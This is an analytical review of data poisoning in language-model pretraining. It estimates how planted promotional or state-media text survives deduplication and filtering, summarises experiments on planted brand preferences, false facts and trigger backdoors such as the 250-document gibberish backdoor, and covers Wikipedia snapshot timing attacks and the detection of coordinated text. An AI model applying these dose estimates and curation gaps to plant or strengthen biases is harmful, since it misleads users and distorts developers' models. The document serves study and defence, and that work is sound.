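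Fang and colleagues compared early and late placement using general web text. They trained models with 7 billion parameters on a mixture in which 10% or 20% of the text came from the strictly filtered dataset. Saving that text for the end gave about the same average score across 22 tasks as spreading it throughout the run. Placement may affect the learning of specific facts differently from general ability. Ettinger and colleagues cite earlier findings that models memorise most strongly near the end of training, so they focused on removing benchmark questions from the later stages.

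Late stages can also change which texts the model reads. Olmo 3's midtraining used about 70% of the available Wikipedia question text but under 2% of the high-quality web text. Even if all 40 campaign texts qualified, the model would on average read fewer than one of them in this stage. An article that had produced three question documents would contribute about two readings. If there were no independent pages and the questions concerned the rival's merits, the campaign would account for about 24% of exposures in this stage.

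Source labels might let a model learn which sites to rely on. Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, tested this by fine-tuning models on definitions of invented names. One tag marked definitions that agreed with the question-and-answer pairs in the training data, and another marked definitions that did not. The researchers then trained the models on new definitions with the same tags. When answering questions, the models relied more on the new definitions whose tag had earlier marked the definitions that agreed.

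Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), whose invented biographies Gu and colleagues adapted, found that small models stored fewer useful biographies when most of the training text was junk. Labelling the useful text with a source name, similar to putting "wikipedia.org" at the top of a page, recovered much of the loss. The models learned which label to favour without being told which.

Both experiments used artificial data. They suggest that labels could make one reading of a reliable article affect the model more than one reading of a store page, which would lower a campaign's influence without changing its dose share. For this to happen, the model would have to be able to learn from the training data that the article's source is more reliable.

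### False text inside a favoured source

Each of these methods also strengthens any false text in the favoured source. If the Wikipedia article praised the campaign's printer instead of its rival, training on it ten times would raise the campaign's share from 20.9% to 25% with the independent pages present. Without those pages, no text would oppose the campaign. Rewriting could then turn one false sentence into many differently worded texts, since Graf and colleagues found that most claims of this kind survive paraphrasing.

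Developers also favour sources with less oversight than Wikipedia. WebText2, a collection of pages that Reddit users had linked to, had a weight of 22% in GPT-3's training mixture and was used for 2.9 epochs. In Olmo 3's midtraining, questions written from Reddit posts and comments made up 5.9% of the text, almost twice the share of questions written from Wikipedia. Olmo 3's developers used only forums on academic subjects, which probably excludes most discussion of printers.

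Wikipedia's editors remove most vandalism, but a training dataset preserves each article as it stood at one moment. Carlini and colleagues (2024) studied how Wikipedia's periodic snapshots could capture malicious edits before editors reverted them. They estimated that an attacker could affect about 6.5% of articles in a snapshot if nobody took further precautions. They based this estimate on the timing of snapshots and reversions, and did not test it by making malicious edits.

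They notified the maintainers and recommended making snapshot timing harder to predict, or allowing time for corrections before releasing a snapshot. Developers can also take precautions, such as comparing snapshots from different dates and checking any claim that appears in only one of them. This is especially worthwhile for a snapshot they intend to reuse, because an error in it can pass into several generations of models long after Wikipedia's editors have corrected it. Olmo 3's developers, for example, took their 2023 copy of Wikipedia from an older dataset.

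## Training experiments that measure the effect of planted text

The campaign in the worked example had an effective dose of 40 and a dose share of about 21%. Researchers measure how a dose changes a model's answers by training one model with planted text and another on clean text, then comparing the two.

### Planted preferences at a rate of 0.1%

Zhang, Rando and colleagues ran the first training experiment on untriggered poisoning in pretraining. They trained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each, of which 0.1% were planted. The planted text covered 50 product comparisons, such as Netflix against Amazon Prime Video, and 50 factual comparisons. In the factual comparisons it always favoured the wrong answer, for example that Mont Blanc is taller than Everest.

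For each comparison, a language model wrote 50 questions, each with two answers, one favouring each side. The researchers planted 40 of the questions, formatted as chatbot conversations, with the answers they wanted the trained model to learn, and kept 10 for testing. They then checked whether the trained model gave the answer favouring the planted side a higher probability than the other answer.

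The researchers then turned the models into chatbots in two stages of post-training, first on example conversations and then on pairs of better and worse answers. The poisoned models still favoured the planted side, for both products and facts. One 7-billion-parameter model produced the claim that California is larger than Texas, with made-up areas for both states to support it. The strength of the effect showed no clear relation to model size.

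The dose was large. All 100 comparisons appear to have shared one poisoned dataset, judging by the number of models the researchers planned to release. If so, each comparison had about a million planted tokens, or about 20,000 exposures of 50 tokens each. The researchers tested lower poisoning rates only for a backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish, and that backdoor still worked at 0.001%.

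### Planted preferences at lower rates

Graf and colleagues tested planted brand preferences at poisoning rates down to 0.001%. They trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text from Olmo 3's data, using about 40 tokens per parameter. The planted text in each poisoned model's training data favoured one brand over a rival, either Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, or Pfizer over Moderna. They wrote 60 short questions and answers for each pair, planted 40 and kept 20 for testing.

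To score a model, the researchers swapped the two brand names in each test answer to make an otherwise identical answer favouring the rival, then compared the probabilities the model assigned to the two versions. A score of 50% means no overall preference, and 100% means a complete preference for the planted brand. The clean models scored between 51% and 57%. The table shows how many percentage points higher the poisoned models scored than clean models of the same size, before and after instruction tuning, which trains a model on example conversations. The tuning data contained no planted text.

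| Parameters | 0.001% planted: before / after tuning | 0.01% planted: before / after | 0.1% planted: before / after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0 / 1.8 | 9.5 / 5.5 | 18.6 / 7.4 |
| 150 million | 4.7 / 3.1 | 16.0 / 5.3 | 20.1 / 5.6 |
| 260 million | 6.5 / 4.2 | 15.1 / 2.9 | 19.6 / 4.9 |
| 709 million | 11.1 / 1.5 | 17.6 / 2.7 | 20.7 / 0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 / 2.3 | 18.7 / 3.3 | 19.0 / 2.6 |

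Before tuning, the lowest rate of planted text raised the largest model's score from 52.5% to 63.7%. A hundred times as much planted text raised it to 71.5%, so the lowest rate was enough to produce more than half of that increase.

After tuning, the shifts in the two largest models range from 0.9 to 3.3 points and do not grow with the dose. All six are positive, which suggests that some preference remains. But the three shifts at each model size are measured against the same clean model, and the results have no error ranges, so chance could account for much of the shifts.

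The format of the planted text made little difference before tuning. At the 0.1% rate, transcripts with speaker labels, questions and answers marked only "Q" and "A", and unlabeled plain text each shifted scores by 17 to 21 points. After tuning, the plain text had no measurable effect on the largest model (−0.3 points), while the other two formats still shifted scores by 2.2 to 2.6 points. The plain text is the most like ordinary web writing, but it was still a question followed by an answer, and none of the formats resembles a store page.

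### Why tuning removed more of the effect in larger models

At the 0.1% rate, the smallest model kept about 40% of its shift through tuning and the largest kept 14%. Graf and colleagues did not test why, but a change in test format may explain the difference. They tested each model in the same format as its planted text before tuning, and in a chat format that was new to it afterwards. A larger model may tie a preference more closely to the format in which it was learned.

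Another possible cause is the tuning procedure, which was the same for every model size. Developers usually make smaller adjustments when they tune larger models, so this procedure may have overwritten more of what the larger ones learned in pretraining. Larger models may also learn to give balanced answers more readily from the tuning conversations.

The two studies had different results on how well planted preferences survive tuning. Zhang, Rando and colleagues found a lasting bias in models of up to 7 billion parameters, with about a million planted tokens per comparison. Graf and colleagues trained their largest model on 52 million planted tokens for a single comparison at the 0.1% rate, and tuning removed most of the effect. A larger dose evidently does not guarantee that a preference will last, and differences in the tuning data or method may matter more. It is therefore unsafe to assume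 that instruction tuning will remove a planted preference from a large commercial model.

### How many copies the models read

A rate of 0.001% sounds tiny, but it can mean a lot of repetition. The planted comments that Graf and colleagues used in their filtering tests averaged 37.5 words, or about 50 tokens. If the texts in the training runs were about as long, then

insertions = parameters × 40 × planted rate / 50

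For the largest model at the lowest rate, the number of insertions is 1.3 billion × 40 × 0.00001 / 50 = 10,400. With 40 distinct texts, each appeared in training about 260 times, rising to about 26,000 times at the highest rate.

The researchers added the planted text after curation, so none of these copies had to pass deduplication. If each copy had been a separate page, removing exact duplicates would have reduced the 10,400 pages to 40. The result therefore does not show that a campaign could shift a model by publishing 10,400 such pages.

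The 260 copies are more realistic for text planted in comments on other people's pages, because deduplication tends to miss passages this short. However, at the 0.13% inclusion rate estimated earlier, 10,400 insertions would require attempts on about 8 million pages.

The smallest dose in these experiments, about 520 insertions (13 copies of each text), shifted the 65-million-parameter model by 3.0 points. Only 40 store pages survive in the worked example, but at 500 words each they contain about as many tokens as those insertions. Nobody has tested whether a long page praising a printer affects a model as one exposure or as several.

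### Why 250 documents can be enough for a backdoor

The best-known result on small doses comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and planted 100, 250 or 500 documents in the training data to create a backdoor that would make the model produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared. Each document consisted of the opening of an ordinary text, the trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens.

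The attack failed with 100 documents and succeeded with 250 at every model size. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's. To separate the effect of the amount of training text from that of model size, the researchers also trained the two smaller models on half and twice the usual amount, and the results were similar. They did not test whether the backdoors survive post-training.

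Since no clean text contains the trigger, the planted text has a dose share of 100% whatever the size of the corpus. The constant number of documents would be expected if only the count mattered, but also if dose share mattered and the model needed enough examples to learn the pattern.

Clean text can strengthen a backdoor. In one *Homeopathic Learning* experiment, a model instructed to answer in German wrote 5,000 lists of numbers in reply to a user called Michael. A second model fine-tuned only on these lists never answered in German. When the training data also included 100,000 clean lists written for other users, the fine-tuned model answered in German 72% of the time if the prompt mentioned Michael. The clean lists let the model learn that the name distinguished the poisoned examples. Removing the name from those examples eliminated the effect, so the finding gives little reason to think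 that counter-evidence would strengthen a preference that has no trigger.

Planted text about a printer brand competes with opposing text, and the amount of opposing text grows with the corpus. Suppose a campaign and its opponents each have 250 exposures. In a corpus 20 times as large, the opponents would have about 5,000, and the campaign's dose share would fall from 50% to 4.8%. Souly and colleagues' experiments do not show whether 250 exposures would still be enough.

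Their fine-tuning experiments did include directly competing examples. They trained a model to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger and to refuse them otherwise. Increasing the number of harmless examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed the attack's success. But the researchers always used equal numbers of refusals and poisoned examples.

### Evidence that the count matters

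The size of the campaign needed depends heavily on whether the rate of planted text or the number of insertions matters. In a training run of 6 trillion tokens, about the size of Olmo 3's, a rate of 0.001% would require 1.2 million insertions of 50 tokens. If the count matters instead, the 10,400 insertions that shifted Graf and colleagues' largest model might be enough. The choice of defence also depends on which one matters. Repeating a Wikipedia article that favours a rival would lower the campaign's dose share, but would not help if only the number of planted exposures mattered.

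Graf and colleagues' results before tuning track the number of insertions surprisingly well. The next table compares pairs of models with similar estimated numbers of insertions. In each row, the planted text's share of the training data is ten times as large for the smaller model as for the larger one.

| Estimated insertions | Smaller model | Shift (points) | Larger model | Shift (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
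| 5,200 and 5,700 | 65 million, 0.01% | 9.5 | 709 million, 0.001% | 11.1 |
| 12,000 and 10,400 | 150 million, 0.01% | 16.0 | 1.3 billion, 0.001% | 11.2 |
| 52,000 and 57,000 | 65 million, 0.1% | 18.6 | 709 million, 0.01% | 17.6 |
| 120,000 and 104,000 | 150 million, 0.1% | 20.1 | 1.3 billion, 0.01% | 18.7 |

Three of the four pairs are within two points of each other. By contrast, at a fixed rate of 0.001%, the shift rises from 3.0 points in the smallest model to 11.2 in the largest as the number of insertions increases twentyfold.

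The comparison has two weaknesses. The models differ in size, and Gu and colleagues found that larger models can learn rarer facts. A larger model might therefore match a smaller one with a tenth of the planted share even if the effect depended on the share. The agreement also disappears after tuning. In the first pair, for example, the smaller model keeps a shift of 5.5 points and the larger one keeps 1.5.

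Second, nobody measured the counter-evidence. Ordinary web text seldom states outright that Renault is better than Citroën. If such statements made up one token in a million, the planted text's dose share would be 91% at the lowest rate and 99.9% at the highest. The experiment would then have varied the count greatly but the dose share very little, so it could not show what happens when the amounts of planted text and counter-evidence are closer to equal.

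### Evidence that the share matters

Experiments with substantial counter-evidence have so far used continued pretraining, in which researchers train an existing model further on new text. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on true and false statements about 52 well-known subjects, and varied the proportion of false ones.

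| False statements | Answers giving the planted falsehood |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90% or 100% | over 55%, up to about 64% |

The remaining answers either were correct or matched neither version. The paper's abstract gives a figure of over 55% for the whole range from 50% to 100%, but the detailed results do not support it at 50%. The models had also learned the correct facts in their original training, which gave the true version an advantage that these proportions don't reflect.

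Because the total amount of text was fixed, more false statements also meant fewer true ones. However, the timing of the changes allows a comparison at roughly equal counts of false statements. When all the statements were false, the models' preferences visibly shifted after about 1,000 of the 12,000 training steps. When 10% were false, the models had trained on about 1,200 steps' worth of false text by the end, yet gave the false answer at most 9% of the time. A similar amount of false text thus seems to have had much less effect when true statements outnumbered it nine to one. The comparison is only approximate because a visible shift in preference is not the same measure as the final proportion of false answers.

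In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) continued training two small Qwen2.5 models on statements about capital cities. For each of 11 target countries, the training set had 465 true statements, to which the researchers added either 500 or 1,000 false ones. With 500, 52% of the statements about each target country were false, and the models favoured the false capital in 54.5% of direct tests. With 1,000, 68% were false, and the models favoured the false capital in every direct test.

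One would expect a switch near equality if the share of false statements mattered. But Tian and Rizoiu did not vary the number of true statements, so the count of false statements doubled too. The switch may also occur at a different ratio in other models. In separate runs with models of 8 and 9 billion parameters, 128 false statements per fact were enough to reverse nearly every direct comparison.

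Attempts to repair the poisoned models provide clearer evidence about which clean text competes with a false claim. The models received the same amount of further training on either true statements about the target countries or geography statements that left those countries out. Models trained on the relevant facts favoured the true capital in 163 of 165 comparisons, while those trained on unrelated geography favoured it in only 14, so the unrelated text did almost nothing to dilute the false claim.

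Even the repaired models favoured the true capitals by a much smaller margin than models that had never learned the false ones. Adding counter-evidence after poisoning may not fully undo the effect.

In the main datasets of *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026), each problem appears once with a correct answer and once with a false one. When the false answers followed a coherent rule, models of every size tested showed no preference for the truth. The exception was one false rule, constructed differently, where models preferred the correct answers for reasons that remain unclear.

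The paper also points out that splitting one side into several versions weakens each version in head-to-head comparisons. If half of the training text gives the correct answer and the other half is divided among several false answers, a model that reproduces these frequencies will favour the correct answer over each false one. The same arithmetic could help a campaign. If planted praise for one printer has a dose share of 40% and three rivals split the remaining 60% equally, such a model will favour the planted brand over each rival by two to one.

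The experiments are compatible with a simple account in which a model needs some minimum number of exposures to learn a claim and, if it has also learned competing claims, their proportions influence which one it favours. On this account, the 40 exposures and 21% share in the worked example might both be too low. The 1,020 pages left after random sharding and filtering, with a share of 87%, would be a concern whether the count or the share mattered more.

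### From preference scores to what a model writes

Most of these studies measure which of two supplied answers a model assigns the higher probability. That preference can be much stronger than the effect on what a user sees. Tian and Rizoiu built a game in which a fixed program sends the model yes-or-no questions and uses the replies to choose a country's capital from eight cards. Eight models trained on 1,000 false statements per fact favoured the false capital in 96% to 100% of direct comparisons, but the program chose it only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than with models trained on true statements.

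Planted text can nevertheless affect what a model writes unprompted. Tian and Rizoiu also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 100 short passages from misleading Facebook posts about Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. The posts claimed that police had arrested more than 180 people for arson, but police had charged 24 people over deliberately lit fires. When asked for summaries, opinions and briefings about the fires, the poisoned models stated in 15 of 36 answers that people had been arrested for arson. Models trained on corrected posts stated this in 3 answers, and models trained on neutral text in 1.

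Only seven of the 15 answers that told the false story repeated the figure of 183 from the posts, so a developer who searched the model's output for that number would have missed the other eight. The dose was high, at 1.76% of the training text.

*Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* describes an experiment with a much lower dose, in which Alber and colleagues made medical misinformation 0.001% of a model's training data. Harmful completions increased by 4.8%, while scores on standard benchmarks did not change. The misinformation had no secret trigger, but the experiment did not vary the amount of accurate medical text contradicting it.

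### An experiment that would separate count from share

To separate the two explanations, researchers could train models from scratch on text about invented products. Nothing else in the data would mention these products, so the researchers would know the exact amount of counter-evidence. They would vary the amounts of planted text and counter-evidence independently while keeping the model size fixed, and add unrelated web pages to keep the total amount of training text constant.

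| Run | Planted exposures | Opposing exposures | Dose share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 250 | 250 | 50% |
| B | 2,500 | 2,500 | 50% |
| C | 250 | 2,500 | 9% |
| D | 2,500 | 250 | 91% |

If only the planted count matters, A and C should give the same result, as should B and D. If only the share matters, A and B should match, while C and D should differ greatly. If a minimum number of exposures is needed, the effect should be weak in A and stronger in B, even though their shares are equal.

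Repeating the runs with a larger corpus but the same numbers of exposures would show whether the amount of unrelated text changes the effect. Repeating them with larger models would test whether those models need fewer exposures or a smaller share of planted text in the corpus. The researchers would also need to compare 2,500 copies of a few texts with 2,500 differently worded texts, since deduplication treats the two so differently. Finally, they would need to test what the models recommend in their own words after instruction tuning.

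## Coordinated text found in real training corpora

In the training experiments, researchers added planted text to data that was already curated. Published datasets show how much coordinated text gets through curation in practice. The best-studied example is Chinese state media. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for it in CulturaX, a public web dataset of 6.3 trillion tokens in 167 languages.

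The researchers compared all 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX with two collections of what they call state-coordinated media. One holds 423,134 newspaper articles from 2012 to 2022 that an earlier study had classified as following a central government script. The other holds 198,693 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the thought of Chinese leader Xi Jinping. In CulturaX, 3.1 million documents, or 1.64%, matched.

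State-coordinated text was about 12 times as common as text from Wikipedia when Waight and colleagues searched for both with the same method. Their search for the text of 745,640 Wikipedia articles matched 0.13% of documents. Documents from Chinese Wikipedia's own site make up 0.04% of the Chinese text, and state-coordinated documents are about 41 times as common as these. That ratio exaggerates the difference because it counts state-coordinated text copied anywhere on the web but Wikipedia text on only one site.

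### What counts as a match

The method compares five-word sequences, as MinHash pipelines often do, but measures overlap by cosine similarity. If no sequence occurs twice in the same document, this is

cosine similarity = shared sequences / √(sequences in *A* × sequences in *B*)

The researchers counted a similarity of 0.2 or more as a match. For example, a news article with 400 sequences and a web page with 900 would need to share at least 120, which is 0.2 × √(400 × 900). The threshold is low because a web page often surrounds copied text with menus, advertisements and other articles.

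To check the threshold, two research assistants read pairs of documents and judged whether one had copied the other or both had copied a third. Among pairs with a similarity between 0.2 and 0.3, one assistant found copying in 85.6% and the other in 94.8%. So a small part of the 3.1 million probably matched by coincidence.

Most matching pages have only some passages in common with a state-coordinated article. Waight and colleagues think the most common cause is that standard official phrasing has spread across the Chinese web. A page can repeat an official slogan without arguing for anything, so the number of matches does not exactly measure the effective dose.

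Only 12.2% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so a developer who blocked all of those sites would still keep most of this text. The ten domains with the most matches included a biotechnology company, a machinery manufacturer and a site for reading fiction.

CulturaX's developers built the dataset from mC4, a multilingual version of C4, and four releases of OSCAR, another collection derived from Common Crawl. Waight and colleagues describe the result as cleaned and deduplicated but do not give the filters or their settings. The share of coordinated text was highest in the mC4 portion, at 2.1%, according to *How much Chinese state coordinated media appears in LLM training data?*, a page on the study's website. These figures describe what remained after curation. The study did not count the same text in the raw crawls, so the fraction that survived curation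 is unknown.

MinHash can miss copied passages like these, as it would miss the shared endorsement in the earlier example. If two pages reprint the same 400 sequences and each adds 500 of its own, MinHash has only about a 0.06% chance of matching them at FineWeb's settings.

### The share on one subject

The 1.64% figure covers documents on all topics. Among documents that mention Chinese political leaders or institutions, between 3.3% and 24% matched, depending on the keywords. The highest rate was for meetings of the Communist Party's Central Committee. Documents about football or the weather matched at about the overall rate.

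Even 24% may understate the dose share, because many of the other 76% of documents about Central Committee meetings may be neutral or come from state outlets outside the two collections. If a tenth of those documents contradicted the official account and the rest took no side, the dose share would be 24 / (24 + 7.6), or 76%. The one-tenth figure is an assumption, and the calculation treats every matching document as supporting the official account, but it shows how a source can supply under 2% of a corpus and most of the text that takes a side on a question.

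The search also missed much of what the state publishes. Waight and colleagues repeated it on a 5% sample of CulturaX, using 7.2 million articles from Xinhua, the largest state news agency, and 89,793 transcripts of state television news. The match rates were higher again, and the pattern across subjects was the same.

### From training data to a model's answers

To test whether such text changes a model, the researchers continued the pretraining of Llama 2, an open model with 13 billion parameters whose original training data contained little Chinese. They used three sets of Chinese documents in separate runs:

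- scripted news articles;
- unscripted articles from state-controlled newspapers, matched to the scripted ones by topic, year and length;
- ordinary CulturaX documents of similar length, excluding any that resembled state-coordinated text.

They then tuned each model on the same English instructions and asked it 144 questions about China in Chinese. GPT-4o judged whether each answer was more favourable to the Chinese government than the answer from a model without the extra pretraining. For the model trained on 6,400 scripted examples, GPT-4o judged its answer more favourable almost 80% of the time, where 50% would mean no change. Each example had at most 512 tokens, so the 6,400 examples totalled no more than 3.3 million tokens.

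The other two sets also made answers more favourable, but by less, so part of the effect comes from training on Chinese text in general and part is specific to the scripts. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered that it is, but after training on 64,000 scripted examples it answered that China is a democracy. Tuning on Chinese translations of the instructions weakened the effect. Repeating the experiment with the newer Llama 3.1 gave similar results.

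One of the study's anonymous referees objected that the added text was nearly all propaganda, whereas a commercial model's training data mixes propaganda with neutral and opposing text. The state's text also came after the rest of the model's pretraining data, when new text tends to have more influence. Waight and colleagues accept that the experiment shows only a plausible mechanism. It does not show what happens at the 1.64% found in CulturaX, or at 24% on one subject.

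Nobody outside the companies can count this text in the training data of closed commercial models, so the researchers looked for traces of it in the models' output. They chose 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of state-coordinated media and gave five OpenAI and Anthropic models the first ten words of each to see whether they produced the rest. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases nearly word for word, at least as often as they completed common phrases from the rest of CulturaX.

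The official phrases generally had more possible endings, so the models were probably not just guessing. This is good evidence that the companies' training data contained the wording, but it does not show how often the wording appeared or how much opposing text there was.

Next, the researchers asked commercial models the same political questions in Chinese and in English. They translated the answers so that a judge could not tell which language each had come from, then asked the judge which answer was more favourable to the country, leader or institution in question.

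| Model and judge | Subject | Chinese answer judged more favourable |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, nine people | China | 75.3% |
| GPT-3.5, nine people | Other countries | 52.8% |
| GPT-3.5, GPT-4o as judge | China | 72.6% |
| GPT-4o, GPT-4o as judge | China | 84.0% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus as judge | China | 68.8% |
| Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3 Opus as judge | China | 88.2% |

Questions from real users about Xi Jinping or the Communist Party gave similar results. The gap between languages is consistent with state media having influenced the models, but it could also arise because Chinese writing is more favourable to China for reasons unrelated to scripts, or because tuning works less well in Chinese than in English.

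A comparison of 37 countries addresses some of these doubts. Each country is home to at least 70% of the world's speakers of its national language, so its media probably supply much of the text in that language. The researchers asked four models roughly 134 questions per country about its leaders, institutions and political system, in both the national language and English.

The less press freedom a country had, the more likely the answer in its own language was to be the more favourable of the two. In the countries with the freest media, the answer in the national language was about as favourable as the other, or less so. The pattern did not appear for questions about China or the United States, so it does not come from some languages producing warmer answers in general. The pattern was weaker for questions about individual leaders.

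The result is a correlation, and countries that differ in press freedom also differ in many other ways. A government that controls the press can also raise the dose share in two ways, by promoting its own account and by suppressing others, and the comparison cannot separate these effects.

### State media in FineWeb

*The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) looked beyond China by searching FineWeb and FineWeb2 for pages from state media sites. It found 118 million articles in 114 languages. Its definition of state media includes public broadcasters such as the BBC, so it distinguishes editorially independent outlets from state-controlled ones.

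State media supply 0.2% to 0.6% of the English pages in each snapshot. Controlled outlets supplied 39% of those state-media pages in 2013 and 93% in 2025, and the ratio of controlled to independent pages rose from about 0.6 to about 16.

Much of the recent change happened before any filter ran. From late 2024, the number of pages from independent outlets fell several-fold, while pages from controlled outlets changed far less. Li, Haider and colleagues attribute this to publishers blocking web crawlers. In the effective-dose formula, *c* fell sharply for independent outlets but not for controlled ones.

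The figures depend on how the outlets are classified. The study applies 2025 labels to every year. Under these labels, the US government's foreign broadcasters, including Voice of America, are controlled, although they were labelled independent before 2025. With labels from 2022, the controlled share rises from 33% to 82%. Articles from controlled outlets may also be accurate, or cover subjects such as sport.

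FineWeb deduplicates each snapshot separately, which gives this material extra weight. The English part of the collection has 79 million pages but only 21 million distinct web addresses, so the average article appears almost four times. In a sample of 3,000 articles with repeated addresses, 59% were identical each time, and the rest differed only in headers, footers or layout. FineWeb2, which deduplicates across snapshots, has 39 million pages from 37 million addresses. Repeated crawling also multiplies copies of independent journalism if its publishers allow the crawler.

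### Why news passes the filters

News articles use full sentences, are moderately long and rarely repeat themselves, so rule-based filters are unlikely to remove them. Quality classifiers may also favour their subjects, as FineWeb-Edu's does with politics.

Deduplication removes little of a newsroom's output, because the articles it writes each day are mostly different texts, although copies of an agency report may form a duplicate cluster. The 20,000 pages in our printer campaign were based on 400 texts, whereas the collection of scripted Chinese news still held more than 400,000 articles after the researchers removed duplicates.

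Only hundreds of tarpit and Poison Fountain pages were found in Common Crawl, so the 118 million state media articles are much stronger evidence that text from an organised publisher can reach finished training datasets. Li, Haider and colleagues searched only the finished datasets, so the survival rate for news is not known from their work. Developers can also remove such publishers by name, as TildeOpen's did with Russian propaganda.

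### Small languages

State media make up far more of the text in some languages than in English. The last column below is the state media share multiplied by the fraction of those pages that came from controlled outlets.

| Language | Pages in FineWeb2 | From state media | From controlled outlets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 166,000 | 17.8% | 10.4% |
| Turkmen | 238,000 | 8.3% | 5.2% |
| Belarusian | 2.1 million | 7.8% | 4.7% |
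| Norwegian Nynorsk | 1.2 million | 7.7% | 0% |
| Arabic | 62 million | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Russian | 699 million | 1.0% | 0.9% |
| Chinese | 636 million | 0.2% | under 0.2% |

The Uyghur share is high mainly because the corpus contains so little Uyghur text. About 17,000 pages from controlled outlets make up a tenth of it. That is fewer pages than our campaign published about printers, and it would be less than 0.01% of a typical English snapshot. A high state media share need not mean government control. In Norwegian Nynorsk, all of the state media pages come from independent broadcasters.

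Counter-evidence is scarcer in a small language because few people publish in it. A language with 166,000 pages may have no independent account of an event that many English sources describe. Text in other languages can fill some of this gap, but probably not all of it. In the Llama 2 experiment, training on Chinese scripts affected answers in Chinese most, and the effect spread mainly to languages that share many written characters with Chinese.

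Waight and colleagues found a related pattern with text unrelated to propaganda. They asked models at what age children should receive particular vaccine doses, using the main language of each of 59 countries. The models most often gave the US schedule. Where a country's schedule differed from the US one, GPT-4o gave the local answer an estimated 8% of the time if 60% of the language's speakers lived in that country, and 16.8% if 98% did. A health ministry's pages seem to influence the model more when few other countries publish in the same language.

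The figure in the Chinese row is lower than the 1.64% found in CulturaX, but the two studies counted different things. Li, Haider and colleagues counted pages on state media sites, while Waight and colleagues counted official wording wherever it appeared. Counting only the 12.2% of CulturaX matches on known government and news sites lowers that figure to 0.2%, close to the figure in the Chinese row. The close agreement is partly luck, since the datasets and lists of sites differ, but it suggests that counting sites can miss most of the copied text. The figures for other languages may be too low for the same reason.

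### Commercial promotion through search and through training

In 2026, Chinese news media described firms that mass-published fake reviews so that chatbots would recommend their clients' products. Most reported cases of this kind involve live web search, in which a chatbot looks up pages while answering and bases its reply on them.

A page can affect a search-based answer as soon as the search engine lists it, without passing through pretraining deduplication or a quality classifier. One highly ranked page may be enough, and the effect should end if the page disappears. To affect a model through training, the text has to get through curation and change the model's parameters, which may take months, but the effect can outlast the page.

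Li, Haider and colleagues tested how state media affects models' answers when it is supplied through search. They asked four models 720 questions about 251 disputed territories and gave them articles retrieved from the researchers' collection. With state media articles, the models' English answers about who controls a territory agreed with Wikipedia less often in eight of 16 settings and more often in two. Supplying Wikipedia articles instead raised agreement in seven of eight settings, as expected, since Wikipedia was also the standard for comparison.

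When the models received articles only from the country associated with the question's language, their answers varied more between languages than when they received articles from all the countries claiming the territory. None of this involved training, so it doesn't show how the same articles would affect a model pretrained on them.

No documented case appears to show bulk promotional text changing a commercial model through pretraining. Such a case would be hard to establish. An investigator would have to switch off web search, ask about claims that were online before the model's training cutoff, and compare the answers with those of a similar model trained without the promotional pages. For a closed model, only the developer could make that comparison. The lack of known cases is therefore weak evidence that none exist.

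The findings on state media are not enough to judge a short commercial campaign, which has few of a state's advantages. The scripted articles in the Chinese study span 11 years, and hundreds of newspapers and unrelated websites can spread their wording. A printer company may have only a few months to run its campaign and only its own pages to publish it on.

A state can also remove its critics' writing before any crawler finds it. In the worked example, removing the 150 independent pages would raise the campaign's share from 20.9% to 97.6%, even if the campaign added no more pages of praise.

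## Detecting a sudden coordinated volume of text about one entity

A printer company that has only a few sites and a few months to promote its printer has to publish quickly, so the amount of text about the printer should rise suddenly. A filter that scores one document at a time cannot detect this rise, because it gives each of 900 fluent pages praising the printer the same score it would have given that page alone. Current curation pipelines work mainly document by document, as Graf and colleagues point out.

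Researchers who study social media manipulation had the same difficulty with individual accounts. *Detecting Coordinated Activities Through Temporal, Multiplex, and Collaborative Analysis* (2025) explains that bot network operators can adjust each bot's activity to avoid detection, so investigators look for groups of accounts that behave with unusual consistency. The usual signs are identical text, shared links and posts made close together in time, and many campaigns are crude enough to show them. For example, the coordinated accounts studied in *Israel-Hamas War on X* (2026) relied on copied text and concentrated reposting.

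Pooling can reveal a campaign even when every member looks ordinary. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (2026) tested this on groups of accounts that split up the questions used to copy a commercial model. Monitoring accounts one at a time caught none of the groups. Tests on the pooled traffic caught groups in most weeks if their questions came from a dataset on a narrow topic, but not if the questions were broad or came from real users. Praise of a single printer is a narrow topic, so a pooled count might detect it too.

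No published pretraining pipeline appears to count documents about each entity (a named thing such as a product, person or company) and look for sudden rises. But the parts needed to build such a detector exist, and simple arithmetic is enough to estimate roughly how it would behave.

### Counting documents about an entity

The developer first needs to know which entities each document is about. Entity-linking software matches names in a text to entries in a reference list such as Wikipedia. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) linked 2.1 terabytes of training text in about three weeks on one machine with 128 processor cores. Olmo 3's developers had an average of about 373 million documents per snapshot after applying their rules and language filter. At 3 kilobytes each, that is 1.1 terabytes, which would take the same machine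 about 11 days.

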